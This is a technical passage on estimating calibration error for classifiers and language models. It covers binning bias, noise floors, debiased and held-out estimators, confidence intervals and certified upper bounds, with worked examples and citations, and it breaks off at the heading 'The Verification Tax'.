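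*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) compared equal-width and equal-count bins in simulations built to resemble real image classifiers. Equal-count bins came closer to the true error for every binned estimator tested. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave a handful in each lower bin, where the observed accuracy is mostly noise.

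Stated confidences have a different problem because they cluster at round values. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 stated 95 for about 1,300 of its 3,136 answers. Ten equal-count bins would hold 314 answers each, so the answers at 95 would fill about four bins, divided among them only by their order in the file. Equal-width bins keep tied answers together, but round values often sit exactly on a bin edge. With ten equal-width bins, the RMS error of the 600 answers is 0.073 if 0.90 belongs to the bin below and 0.070 if it belongs to the bin above. Both are well below 0.086 because the large gap at 1.00 now shares a bin with smaller ones.

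When a model uses only a few values, binning by exact value avoids both problems, but rare values still need merging. GPT-5.2 used 21 different values, and the 18 least common together accounted for fewer than 500 answers, about 26 each. Evaluators should choose the merging rule before looking at the marks, since a choice made afterwards can change the result. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that the choice of bins lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not, and consider this a particular problem where a regulator wants a single standard.

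### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

If a model states 0.80 for each of the 50 answers in a bin and its true accuracy there is 80%, the expected number of correct answers is 40. One test might have 37 and another 44, giving observed gaps of −0.06 and +0.08. These gaps average to zero over many tests, but ECE takes their absolute values before averaging, so they can't cancel, and the perfectly calibrated bin adds to ECE on nearly every test.

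The size of this contribution follows from two standard facts. If the true accuracy is *p*, the observed accuracy of n_k answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n_k). And a quantity that follows a bell curve around zero lies, on average, √(2/π) or about 0.80 standard deviations away from zero. With *B* equally filled bins, each holds n/B answers, so a calibrated model has an expected plug-in ECE of about

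$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}.$$

For *p* = 0.8 and ten bins, the formula gives a bias of 0.071 with 200 answers, 0.045 with 500 and 0.020 with 2,500. Halving the bias takes four times as many answers. The formula assumes that all bins have the same accuracy, so it slightly overstates the bias if the confidences are spread out and *p* is the overall accuracy.

Roelofs and colleagues show the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences had the same distribution as those of a real image classifier. They generated 200 answers, computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. The estimates were systematically well above zero.

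The bias shrinks as the model's calibration gets worse. When the true gap in a bin is large compared with the noise, chance moves the observed gap up or down without changing its sign, so the errors cancel on average. The table below shows the expected plug-in ECE for a model that is right 80% of the time in each of ten equally filled bins and has the same true gap in every bin.

| True gap in every bin | 200 answers | 500 answers | 2,500 answers |
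|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

So plug-in ECE is fairly accurate for badly calibrated models but inaccurate for well-calibrated ones, which makes a small value unreliable as reassurance. With 500 answers, a true ECE of zero and a true ECE of 0.02 produce almost the same estimate.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how small a calibration error a test can detect at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 answers, the test could reliably detect only RMS errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. Better estimators helped but did not remove this limit.

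### Error bars do not reveal the bias

Adding a margin of error doesn't account for the bias, because the margin measures how much the estimate varies from test to test, and the bias is the same on every test.

The standard deviation is easy to derive for the calibrated model. The size of a bell-curve quantity, with its sign dropped, has a standard deviation of √(1−2/π), about 0.60 of the original one. Averaging over *B* independent bins divides this by √B, which cancels the *B* in the noise of each bin:

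$$\text{SD} \approx \sqrt{1-\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* = 0.8 and 500 answers, this is 0.011, about a quarter of the bias, which was 0.045. For a model whose true ECE is zero, an evaluator who reported the estimate with a margin of two standard deviations would typically give something like 0.045 ± 0.022, a range that excludes zero.

More data doesn't reduce the bias relative to the standard deviation. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so their ratio stays at about 1.3√B, where B is the number of bins. The standard deviation formula doesn't include B, and Roelofs and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the variance hardly depended on the estimator or the number of bins. An evaluator who goes from 10 bins to 40 therefore doubles the bias of a calibrated model's score, while the error bars stay about the same size.

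### The noise floor of a particular test

A reported ECE is useful when compared with the noise floor, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have scored on the same test. The term comes from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who prove that if each bin holds a bounded number of answers, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated model never falls to zero, however many answers the evaluator collects. For example, with 50 answers per bin and *p* = 0.8, the floor is 0.045 for both 10 bins and 10,000 bins.

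When the bins are unequal, the evaluator adds up the expected noise bin by bin, using each bin's stated confidence p_k as its accuracy:

$$\text{noise floor} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\sqrt{n_k\,p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

For the 600 answers, this floor is about 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The row at 1.00 adds nothing to it, because a calibrated model is never wrong there. The observed ECE of 0.068 is far above what a calibrated model would be likely to produce by chance. The five rows other than 1.00 contribute 0.042 of that ECE, which is still above the floor but by a much smaller margin, and the five-point gaps in those rows are partly noise.

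An evaluator can estimate the noise floor by simulation, without a formula. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) recommends consistency resampling, a method from weather forecasting. The evaluator draws *n* confidences at random, with replacement, from those the model stated, and simulates a mark for each that is "correct" with probability equal to the confidence. The evaluator then computes the ECE of the simulated answers with the same bins as the real test, and repeats the whole procedure perhaps a thousand times. The average of the results is the noise floor, and their spread shows how much the ECE could vary by chance. The method works for any binning rule and for the RMS variant.

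Subtracting the floor from the estimate, which gives 0.068 − 0.023 = 0.045, overcorrects because the floor is the bias for a calibrated model, and the bias is smaller for a miscalibrated one. If the true gaps were exactly those in the table of 600 answers, the true ECE would be 0.068 and the plug-in ECE would average about 0.073 over many such tests. The bias would then be about 0.005, roughly a fifth of the floor.

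Two perfectly calibrated models can have quite different expected ECEs on the same questions if their accuracies differ. With 500 answers and ten equally filled bins, the expected ECE is about 0.025 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.055 for one that is right 60% of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the same pattern for squared calibration error, where the bias falls as accuracy rises above 50%. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally likely outcomes, one bin and a single test item. A model that always assigns 100% to the correct outcome scores 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.5, although both are perfectly calibrated. They conclude that ranking models by their raw ECE estimates is unjustified. That seems too strict when the estimates are 0.05 and 0.40, but it is right for the small differences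 that papers about improving calibration often report.

The noise floor also rises when the answers are not independent. In the earlier example of 100 questions reworded six ways each, the 600 answers gave about as much information as 120 independent ones. If the model gave all six versions of a question the same confidence, the floor would be 0.051 instead of 0.023.

On a very small test, the expected ECE of a calibrated model can be higher than the ECE reported. Hiremath and Hiremath, whose ECEs for different amounts of reasoning were inconsistent with their own accuracies, had 40 to 50 usable answers per condition, which they call the minimum for a stable estimate. With about 45 answers, a calibrated model that was right 75% of the time would have an expected ECE of about 0.05, even if all the answers went into one bin. They report an ECE of 0.050 for one condition, with a standard deviation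 of 0.049 between runs, and warn that their estimates are only indicative.

On Humanity's Last Exam, noise matters much less. For RMS error, noise adds a bias of p(1−p)/n_k to each bin's squared gap. If the evaluators put the 2,500 answers into 25 bins of 100, the noise would be at most 5 percentage points in RMS terms. Removing that much before taking the square root would lower the second-placed entry's error from 20 to 19.4, so chance explains almost none of it.

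### Opposite gaps in the same bin

Using fewer bins makes the ECE estimate less noisy, but a wide bin can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9. The model states 0.81 on half the answers in the bin and is right on 71% of them, and it states 0.89 on the other half and is right on 99%. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's error is zero. But at each stated confidence, accuracy is off by 0.10, so the true ECE is 0.10. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because the binned estimate would converge to zero.

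Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove in general that if the bins stay fixed while the test set grows, the plug-in estimate converges to a value at or below the true error. For ECE, the two are equal only if all the gaps within each bin have the same sign. For squared error, the gaps within each bin have to be equal. In the 600-answer example, pooling the answers at 0.95 and 1.00 leaves the ECE at 0.068, because the model is overconfident at both values, but lowers the RMS error from 0.086 to 0.073. Pooling all 600 answers into one bin lowers the ECE to 0.062, because the slight underconfidence at 0.50 cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

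Every binned estimate therefore contains an upward bias from noise and a downward bias from cancellation. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls them the statistical bias and the binning bias, and notes that earlier analyses of equal-count bins had covered only the statistical bias. The estimate alone doesn't show which is larger. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the same estimator was too high or too low depending on the number of bins and answers, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

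One common check is to repeat the calculation with a different number of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* does this on 842 matched answers, for a confidence signal based on how often a model's repeated answers agree, and gets an ECE of 0.070 with 15 bins and 0.068 with 10. This suggests that the choice between 10 and 15 bins matters little here, but it is weak evidence about the bias, because the two estimates share most of it. The average accuracy was 28%, so the noise floor could be as high as 0.04 with ten equally filled bins.

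### What shrinking a real test set does

These formulas assume idealised bins and a bell curve, so it helps to see the bias in real data. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured how strongly a language model preferred "he" or "she" in each of 771 sentences from WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender stereotypes. They counted the model's choice as correct if it matched the stereotype that human annotators had identified. The confidences were internal word probabilities rather than stated ones, but ECE is computed the same way for both. For DeepSeek-8B, they drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes and computed the ECE of every subset.

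| Sentences in the subset | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean ECE falls steadily as the subsets grow, by a total of 0.023, although the model and the source of the sentences stay the same. The bias is modest because DeepSeek-8B is badly calibrated on this task. A calibrated model with similar accuracy, about 65%, would have an expected ECE of about 0.17 with 50 sentences split equally among ten bins.

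The standard deviations in the last column are too small, especially towards the bottom, because Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement. Two subsets of 500 from the same 771 sentences must share at least 229, so their ECEs will be similar. The usual correction for an average is to divide by √((771 − N)/770), where *N* is the subset size. This raises the figure for 50 sentences only from 0.038 to 0.039, but the figure for 500 from 0.008 to 0.013. The corrected figures also shrink roughly with the square root of the subset size, as expected, since 0.039 divided by √10 is 0.012. Someone planning a fresh test of 500 items should expect a spread of about 0.013. The subsets also can't show how far the ECE of the full 771 sentences is from the true value, because that ECE, 0.240, is itself a plug-in estimate.

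### Subtracting the noise

The upward bias has a neat remedy for squared error. Noise adds p(1−p)/n_k to the expected squared gap of a bin, and the evaluator can estimate that amount from the bin's own answers and take it away:

$$\text{debiased squared error} = \sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{n_k}{n}\left[(\bar y_k-\bar f_k)^2-\frac{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

For the 600 answers in their six exact-value bins, the squared error is 0.00735 and the estimated noise is 0.00175. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0056, whose square root gives a debiased RMS error of 0.075, down from 0.086. If the model is nearly calibrated, the difference can be negative, and evaluators then usually report zero. The correction doesn't recover overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin, so with wide bins it gives an accurate estimate of the binned error, which can be smaller than the model's full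 calibration error.

Absolute error can't be corrected this way, because the amount that noise adds to an absolute gap depends on the size of the true gap, as the earlier table showed, and that size is unknown. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting. Anyone who needs ECE itself, rather than the RMS version, has to accept some bias and can at best choose its direction.

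### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Other methods choose the number of bins to balance the two biases. Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until a higher-confidence bin has lower accuracy than the bin before it. They treat such a drop as a sign of noise, so the method then returns to the previous number of bins. They tested it on choosing the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. ECE-sweep led to the same choice as their best reference estimate for seven classifiers, and ordinary ECE did for three. The debiased estimator did better than ECE-sweep when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated, and slightly worse on the realistic models.

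Moore and colleagues use ECE-sweep for all their calibration results on language models. This is risky because ECE-sweep treats any fall in accuracy at higher confidence as sampling noise, but a language model's answers at "100%" may really be less accurate than its answers at "90%", as they are in the invented test. On those 600 answers, the method would stop at two or three bins, depending on how ties were broken, and give an ECE of 0.062. This is close to 0.068 because most of the gaps have the same sign. But the bins would merge the row at 1.00 with its neighbours and hide its twenty-point gap, which is the most important result in the table.

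Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, observe that computing binned ECE amounts to fitting a curve to the test data and measuring its distance from the diagonal. With too many bins, the curve overfits, meaning that it fits chance variation in the sample. To avoid this, they choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They fit curves with different numbers of bins to part of the test set, then use the number that best predicts the marks in the rest. This method doesn't require accuracy to rise with confidence.

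Kängsepp and colleagues also tried replacing the bins with a line made of a few connected straight segments. They tested the methods on classifiers for synthetic images, where a million spare images gave them a very good estimate of the true curve. With 1,000 test images, the curve from 15 equal-count bins was off by 0.013 on average. Choosing the number of bins by cross-validation reduced the error to 0.011, and using the connected line reduced it to 0.008. With 10,000 images, the methods differed less, with errors of 0.007, 0.006 and 0.005.

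A simple rule is to set the number of bins to the square root of the number of answers. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, tested this rule on samples of 30 to 500 and found that the number of bins seems to grow slightly too fast with sample size. The noise formula suggests why, since with 10,000 answers the rule gives 100 bins, and a calibrated model that is right 80% of the time would still show an ECE of about 0.03.

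### Smoothing, and methods without bins

Kernel estimators don't use bins, so their results don't jump when a confidence crosses a bin edge. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.83, they take a weighted average of the marks on all the answers, giving the most weight to those with confidences near 0.83. The evaluator still faces a trade-off between bias and variance when choosing the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off. A wide bandwidth lets opposite gaps cancel, as a wide bin does, and a narrow one makes the estimate noisier.

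The evidence on kernel estimators conflicts. In Posocco and Bonnefoy's tests, a kernel estimator was the most accurate at almost every sample size for confidence in the predicted answer, though many of the methods performed similarly above 300 samples. Roelofs and colleagues compared seven estimators and found that a different kernel estimator had by far the largest bias on realistic models, but the smallest when the model was perfectly calibrated. They attribute the large bias to the method's settings, which suited an earlier synthetic example but not the heavily skewed confidences of real classifiers. Stated confidences that take only five or six round values are even further from the smooth distribution these estimators assume, and they can be binned by exact value instead.

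Smooth ECE, which Berta and colleagues include in their comparison, sets its bandwidth automatically, but it measures something slightly different from true ECE: it tracks how far the model's confidences are from the nearest set of perfectly calibrated ones. In the earlier example where a model states 74.9% when right and 75.1% when wrong, true ECE jumps to 0.38, while smooth ECE stays small because moving every confidence by 0.1 percentage points would restore perfect calibration. For most practical purposes, smooth ECE is the more sensible measure in that case. The two values are not interchangeable, so a report has to specify which one it gives.

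Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and bandwidths by adding up the errors. They sort the answers by confidence, keep a running total of mark minus confidence, divided by *n*, and report the total's range, its highest value minus its lowest. A calibrated model's total fluctuates around zero, and a stretch of overconfident answers pulls it steadily down. For the 600 answers, the total rises to 2/600 after the row at 0.50 and ends at −37/600, a range of 0.065. A calibrated model would have a range of about 0.021. The method also detects the miscalibration in the example with 0.81 and 0.89, where the total falls to −0.05 before returning to zero. But the true ECE in that example is 0.10, so the range doesn't measure the average gap and is better suited to detecting miscalibration than to describing its size.

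### Checking on held-out answers

The underlying cause of the upward bias, beyond the bins, is that the plug-in method uses the same marks both to estimate the accuracy in a bin and to judge how far the model's confidence is from it. V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, uses different answers for these two steps. It fits a curve to four fifths of the answers and uses the curve only to decide whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence. Each answer in the remaining fifth then contributes its confidence minus its mark where the curve indicates overconfidence, and its mark minus its confidence where the curve indicates underconfidence. This is repeated until each fifth has been held out once, and the estimate is the average of all the contributions.

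At each confidence level, the contributions average out to the true size of the gap if the curve has the gap's direction right, and to minus that size if it doesn't. Mistakes about direction can therefore only lower the expected estimate. They tend to lower it only slightly, because the direction is hardest to find where the gap is close to zero.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with 915 to 10,177 test items each. They generated new marks from a fitted curve so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that use the same marks twice were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true ECE. But for plain ECE, the old method with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate overall as V-ECE, and estimators that use the marks twice were better at ranking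 models. In this setting, V-ECE's tendency to err in a known direction is a stronger reason to use it than its accuracy.

That direction is useful to someone who wants to show that a model is miscalibrated, because noise in the fitted curve is unlikely to produce an estimate of 0.06. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to show good calibration, because a low V-ECE can mean either that the gaps are small or that the test set was too small to detect them.

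## Turning the estimate into an upper bound

A certificate puts an upper limit on the true ECE, which neither a small estimate nor a passed test does.

### Why a passed test limits nothing

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of perfect calibration for scores that can take any value. The test computes the debiased squared error with several numbers of bins and rejects perfect calibration if any result is too large compared with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce.

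A badly calibrated model can also pass such a test, as the 0.50 row of the invented test showed. The usual 5% limit on false alarms does not restrict how often this happens. For example, a "test" that ignored the answers and failed one model in twenty at random would fail calibrated models only 5% of the time, but it would also pass 95% of the worst-calibrated models.

Passing a calibration test is evidence of good calibration only if the tester also works out the test's power, the chance that it detects a given amount of miscalibration. If any model with a true calibration error of 0.10 or more would fail at least 95% of the time, a pass supports the claim that the error is below 0.10. Lee and colleagues prove guarantees of this form, but they assume that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, and the size of the error their test can detect depends on how smoothly it varies. Reports of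 "no significant miscalibration" rarely include a power calculation.

Swapping the hypotheses is simpler. The tester assumes that the error is at least 0.10 and rejects that assumption if it would make the data surprising. Rejection certifies that the error is below 0.10. The upper end of a confidence interval gives the result of this test for every threshold at once.

### A confidence interval for the squared error

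Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, start from the debiased squared error of the previous section, here called *T*. They estimate its variability from the same bins. If bin *k* has an observed gap g_k, and v_k is the variance of mark minus confidence within it, their formula reduces for stated confidence to

$$\hat\sigma^2=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k^4-\Big(\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k^2\Big)^2+4\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k^2\,v_k .$$

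The top of the 95% interval is *T* + 1.96σ̂/√*n*. The bottom needs more care because a squared error can't be negative, and because the spread of *T* shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n* when a model is perfectly calibrated. Sun and colleagues therefore include zero in the interval only when *T* is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it. Taking square roots of the endpoints converts the interval to RMS error.

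For the 600 invented answers, with one bin per stated confidence, *T* is 0.0056 and σ̂ is 0.069. The estimated RMS error is 0.075, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.105. ECE never exceeds RMS error, so 0.105 is also an approximate upper limit on the true ECE.

The interval's coverage is only approximate for a finite number of answers. Sun and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the intended level as the number of answers grows without limit, provided that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, the bins narrow fast enough, and each bin's expected number of answers grows while its share of the total shrinks to zero.

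Clustered confidences violate the last condition. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers in Dai and Wang's test, so the bin containing 95 holds at least 42% of the answers however narrow it is. For a model that uses a few fixed values and is clearly miscalibrated, ordinary large-sample theory still supports the formula for the top end, but not the rule for including zero. That rule adds up the noise from every possible bin, including empty ones, so it includes zero too readily when confidences are clustered.

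### The bootstrap, and a test on language models

Evaluators usually put error bars on a calibration error with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original answers, with replacement, and recomputes the error on each. In simulations with 100 answers, repeated 1,000 times per setting, Sun and colleagues found that 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time when that error was small. Their own intervals contained it about as often as intended. A likely reason for the bootstrap's failure is that drawing with replacement puts copies of the same answer into a bin. These copies all differ from the stated confidence in the same direction, so they look like a real gap between confidence and accuracy.

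The method used to compute the interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, Sun and colleagues estimated an RMS calibration error of 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration because it excludes zero. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero. The bootstrap interval is higher at both ends, so if the model is in fact calibrated, the bootstrap would have wrongly suggested that it wasn't.

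They also tested the stated confidence of four open language models on 100 business ethics questions from MMLU. With 20 bins, the plug-in ECE was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. By their method, only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. They warn that readers could easily mistake the other three figures for clear evidence of miscalibration. The warning is fair, because a calibrated model that was right 70% of the time and stated five confidence values equally often would have an expected ECE of about 8% on 100 questions.

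But these results don't show that the three models are well calibrated. With 100 answers and 20 bins, the rule puts zero into a 90% interval whenever the debiased RMS error is below about 0.12, so a model with an estimated error of 0.11 would count as not significantly miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval touches zero can argue that the model is "indistinguishable from being calibrated" on the given data. With only ten questions, a provider could say that of almost any model. An interval is reassuring when its upper end is low. One of their image classifiers had an estimated error of 1.05% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with an interval from 0 to 2.3%, and the useful figure is the 2.3%.

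The interval also depends on the model not having seen the test questions in training. Sun and colleagues mixed training images into the test set of an overfitted classifier. The estimated error fell as the share of training images rose, and was close to zero when the test set contained only training images. A language model that has memorised a benchmark's answers could look well calibrated for the same reason.

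### Why continuous confidences defeat any assumption-free bound

If a model never states the same confidence twice, an upper bound on its calibration error cannot be small unless it assumes something about how accuracy varies with confidence. We can see why by comparing two possible worlds in which a model's confidences all lie very close to 0.80 without ever repeating.

- In one world, every question has an 80% chance of a correct answer. The model is almost perfectly calibrated.
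- In the other, each exact confidence value has an accuracy of either 100% or 0%. A random 80% of the values always go with correct answers and the rest always go with wrong ones. The gap is 0.20 at most values and 0.80 at the others, so the true ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The evaluator sees one answer per value, and about 80% of the answers are correct in both worlds, so the evaluator cannot tell the worlds apart from the data. A valid 95% bound must be 0.32 or more at least 95% of the time in the second world. It is therefore that high equally often in the first world, where the true error is about zero.

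Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a general version of this for intervals for the accuracy at a stated confidence that are valid for every possible source of data. If the confidences vary continuously, a 95% interval of this kind must also contain the next answer's mark, which is 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. When the true accuracy is 50% at every confidence, the interval must therefore include both 0 and 1 on at least 90% of questions, however much data the evaluator has. The restriction disappears when the model's confidences can take only a limited set of values, such as whole percentages or scores sorted into bins. It still applies to scores adjusted with a smooth formula, as in the common recalibration methods Platt scaling and temperature scaling.

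Rossellini and colleagues quantify how limited the list of confidence values must be. Suppose a procedure takes *n* marked answers and returns a model whose true ECE is at most *c*, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source of the data. If *c* and δ are small enough, the returned model must usually give most of its answers one of at most *n*² confidence values. This also restricts tests of existing models, because a developer with a reliable test could easily build such a procedure by training any model, testing it, and falling back on a constant confidence if the model failed.

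The *n*² reflects how often values repeat, since *n* answers spread evenly over *k* values contain about *n*²/(2*k*) pairs that share a value. Only these pairs can show which of the two worlds the evaluator is in. With 600 answers, there are about 1,800 such pairs if the model uses 101 whole percentages, but most likely none if it uses a million values. The theorem's constants are loose. When *c* and δ are both 0.05, the probability it guarantees is below zero, so it rules out nothing, although the argument from the two worlds still applies there.

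An upper bound on calibration error requires an assumption that limits how fast or how much accuracy changes with confidence. Assuming only that accuracy varies continuously is not enough, because a continuous curve can still swing between 0 and 1 in the tiny gaps between the tested confidences, and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration of that kind. An evaluator can still show that a model is badly calibrated without limiting the curve, since sixteen wrong answers at a stated confidence of 1.00 count against the model under any assumptions.

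Switching to another measure of calibration helps a developer only in some cases. One such measure, the distance from calibration, is the average amount a model's confidences would have to change for the model to be perfectly calibrated. In *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, Qiao (2026) proves that an estimate of this distance that is neither much too high nor much too low requires a sample that grows with the number of possible inputs, which is practically unlimited for a language model. Rossellini and colleagues, however, describe the distance as easy to estimate.

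A sample on the order of 8,000 is enough to keep the estimate from being more than 0.05 too high. But someone certifying good calibration needs protection against an estimate that is too low, and for that the sample has to keep growing. Two related measures avoid this problem, although a bound on either is not a bound on ECE. Smooth calibration error needs a sample on the order of 400 for the same margin, and evaluators can estimate cutoff calibration error, which concerns decisions at a threshold, without assumptions.

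### Limiting the curve, or adding noise to the confidence

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to get a guaranteed upper bound on true ECE when confidences are continuous. Both bounds hold at every sample size.

The first limits the accuracy curve's total movement, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. If accuracy never falls as confidence increases, the total is at most 1. A curve with a few dips can also stay within a limit of 1. In the invented test, accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.90 and then drops to 0.80, a total movement of 0.45. No finite sample can confirm the limit, so the evaluator has to defend it on other grounds.

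The evaluator then splits the answers into two parts. An algorithm fits a step-shaped curve of accuracy against confidence to the first part, with a penalty for each movement up or down. On the second part, the evaluator averages the distance between the stated confidence and the fitted curve. The bound is this average plus margins for every possible source of error, including errors in the curve. These margins are large on small tests. With 600 answers split in half, a movement limit of 1 and the 5% error probability shared equally among the steps, one margin alone is at least 0.18.

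The second method replaces the assumption with a change to the model. The system adds a little random noise to each confidence before anyone uses it. Each noisy confidence could have come from many nearby original values, so its accuracy is an average over those values, and the accuracy curve cannot jump. Ciosek and colleagues derive exact limits on the new curve's slope and curvature that hold whatever the shape of the original curve.

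With their noise setting of 1/64, the noise typically moves a confidence by one or two percentage points. This barely affected how well three classifiers for film reviews, spam and images separated the two classes. The certificate applies only to the noisy confidences, so users must see those. The noise also adds a small calibration error, since a model that correctly stated 0.75 every time would now state values scattered around 0.75.

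The noise method gave the tightest bounds in the experiments, but its margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes eight times as many answers. In theory, the movement limit's margin shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Even with added noise, a certificate accurate to between 0.01 and 0.02 took about ten million samples. Ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three of the four synthetic curves. On the fourth, its error stayed large no matter how large the sample was, and an evaluator couldn't tell from an ordinary test which kind of curve a model has.

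### A bound for models that state few values

Stated confidences usually cluster on a few round values, which makes an upper bound much easier to obtain. The evaluator groups the answers by exact stated confidence. Let c_k be one of these values, a_k the model's true accuracy at that value, and ȳ_k its observed accuracy. The argument uses two standard inequalities.

By Jensen's inequality, the average size of a quantity is never smaller than the size of its average. The observed gap ȳ_k − c_k averages out to the true gap a_k − c_k over many tests, so

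$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar y_k-c_k|\;\ge\;|a_k-c_k| .$$

Plug-in ECE is biased upward, which helps when we want an upper bound. On average, it is at least as large as the error it estimates, so a dangerously low estimate can only come from chance variation in the sample.

McDiarmid's inequality limits the bad luck. It applies to any quantity computed from independent observations when changing one observation can move the result only slightly. Changing one mark from right to wrong moves ȳ_k by 1/n_k. That group has a weight of n_k/n, so the plug-in ECE moves by at most 1/*n*. The inequality then implies that the plug-in ECE falls more than *t* below its average with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

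$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|a_k-c_k|\;\le\;\text{plug-in ECE}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The left side is the calibration error, with each confidence value weighted by how often it came up in the test. For the 600 invented answers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.050, so the bound is 0.068 + 0.050 = 0.118.

A claim about the whole population needs a wider margin, because the test may have contained too few answers at the badly calibrated confidence values. Replacing one answer can now change the confidence as well as the mark, so the new answer may fall in a different group and change the plug-in ECE by up to 2/*n*. The margin therefore doubles to √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.100, and the bound on the true ECE is 0.168.

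| Answers | Margin for the sampled mix | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.245 |
| 600 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 2,500 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 60,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

A population margin of 0.01 therefore requires about 60,000 answers, compared with the millions that Ciosek and colleagues need for continuous scores. The bound is still conservative. For the same 600 answers, it gives a limit of 0.168, while the approximate interval described earlier gave 0.105. The bound is higher because its guarantee holds at every sample size.

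The argument fails if the evaluator groups different confidences together. In the earlier example, a model was underconfident at 0.89 and overconfident by the same amount at 0.81. If the two values are pooled, the plug-in ECE settles near zero, and with 60,000 answers the formula would give a "bound" of about 0.01 on a true ECE of 0.10. Jensen's inequality still holds for the pooled bin, but it only guarantees that the estimate is on average at least as large as the pooled gap, which is zero.

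With many distinct confidence values, the bound is still valid but useless. If every confidence is unique, each group holds one answer, and the plug-in ECE is the average distance between confidence and mark. For a calibrated model with confidences near 0.80, that distance is 0.2 on 80% of the answers and 0.8 on the rest, so the average is 0.32. This equals the true ECE in the second of the two worlds above, which the data could not rule out.

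Between these cases, how loose the bound is depends on how many distinct confidence values the model uses. GPT-5.2 used 21 over 3,136 answers. With that many groups, noise would add at most about 0.04 to the plug-in ECE of a calibrated model, and the population margin would add another 0.044 to the bound. A well-calibrated model could therefore realistically get a bound below 0.10.

If a model uses too many different confidence values, the team can round each one to the nearest 5% before anyone acts on it. The bound then applies only to the rounded confidences. The model that states 74.9% when right and 75.1% when wrong has a calibration error of 0.38 before rounding and zero after. Ciosek and colleagues warn that sorting scores into buckets is likely to make a classifier perform worse, but a language model that already states mostly round numbers would lose little performance.

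The guarantee requires independent answers. If the 600 questions are really 100 originals, each worded six ways, changing one original can change six marks, so the evaluator has to use *n* = 100 in the margin. For the sampled mix, this raises the margin from 0.050 to 0.122. The guarantee also covers only one attempt. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and publishes the lowest bound should divide δ by ten, which raises the margin only to 0.066 with 600 independent questions.

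### The Verification Tax

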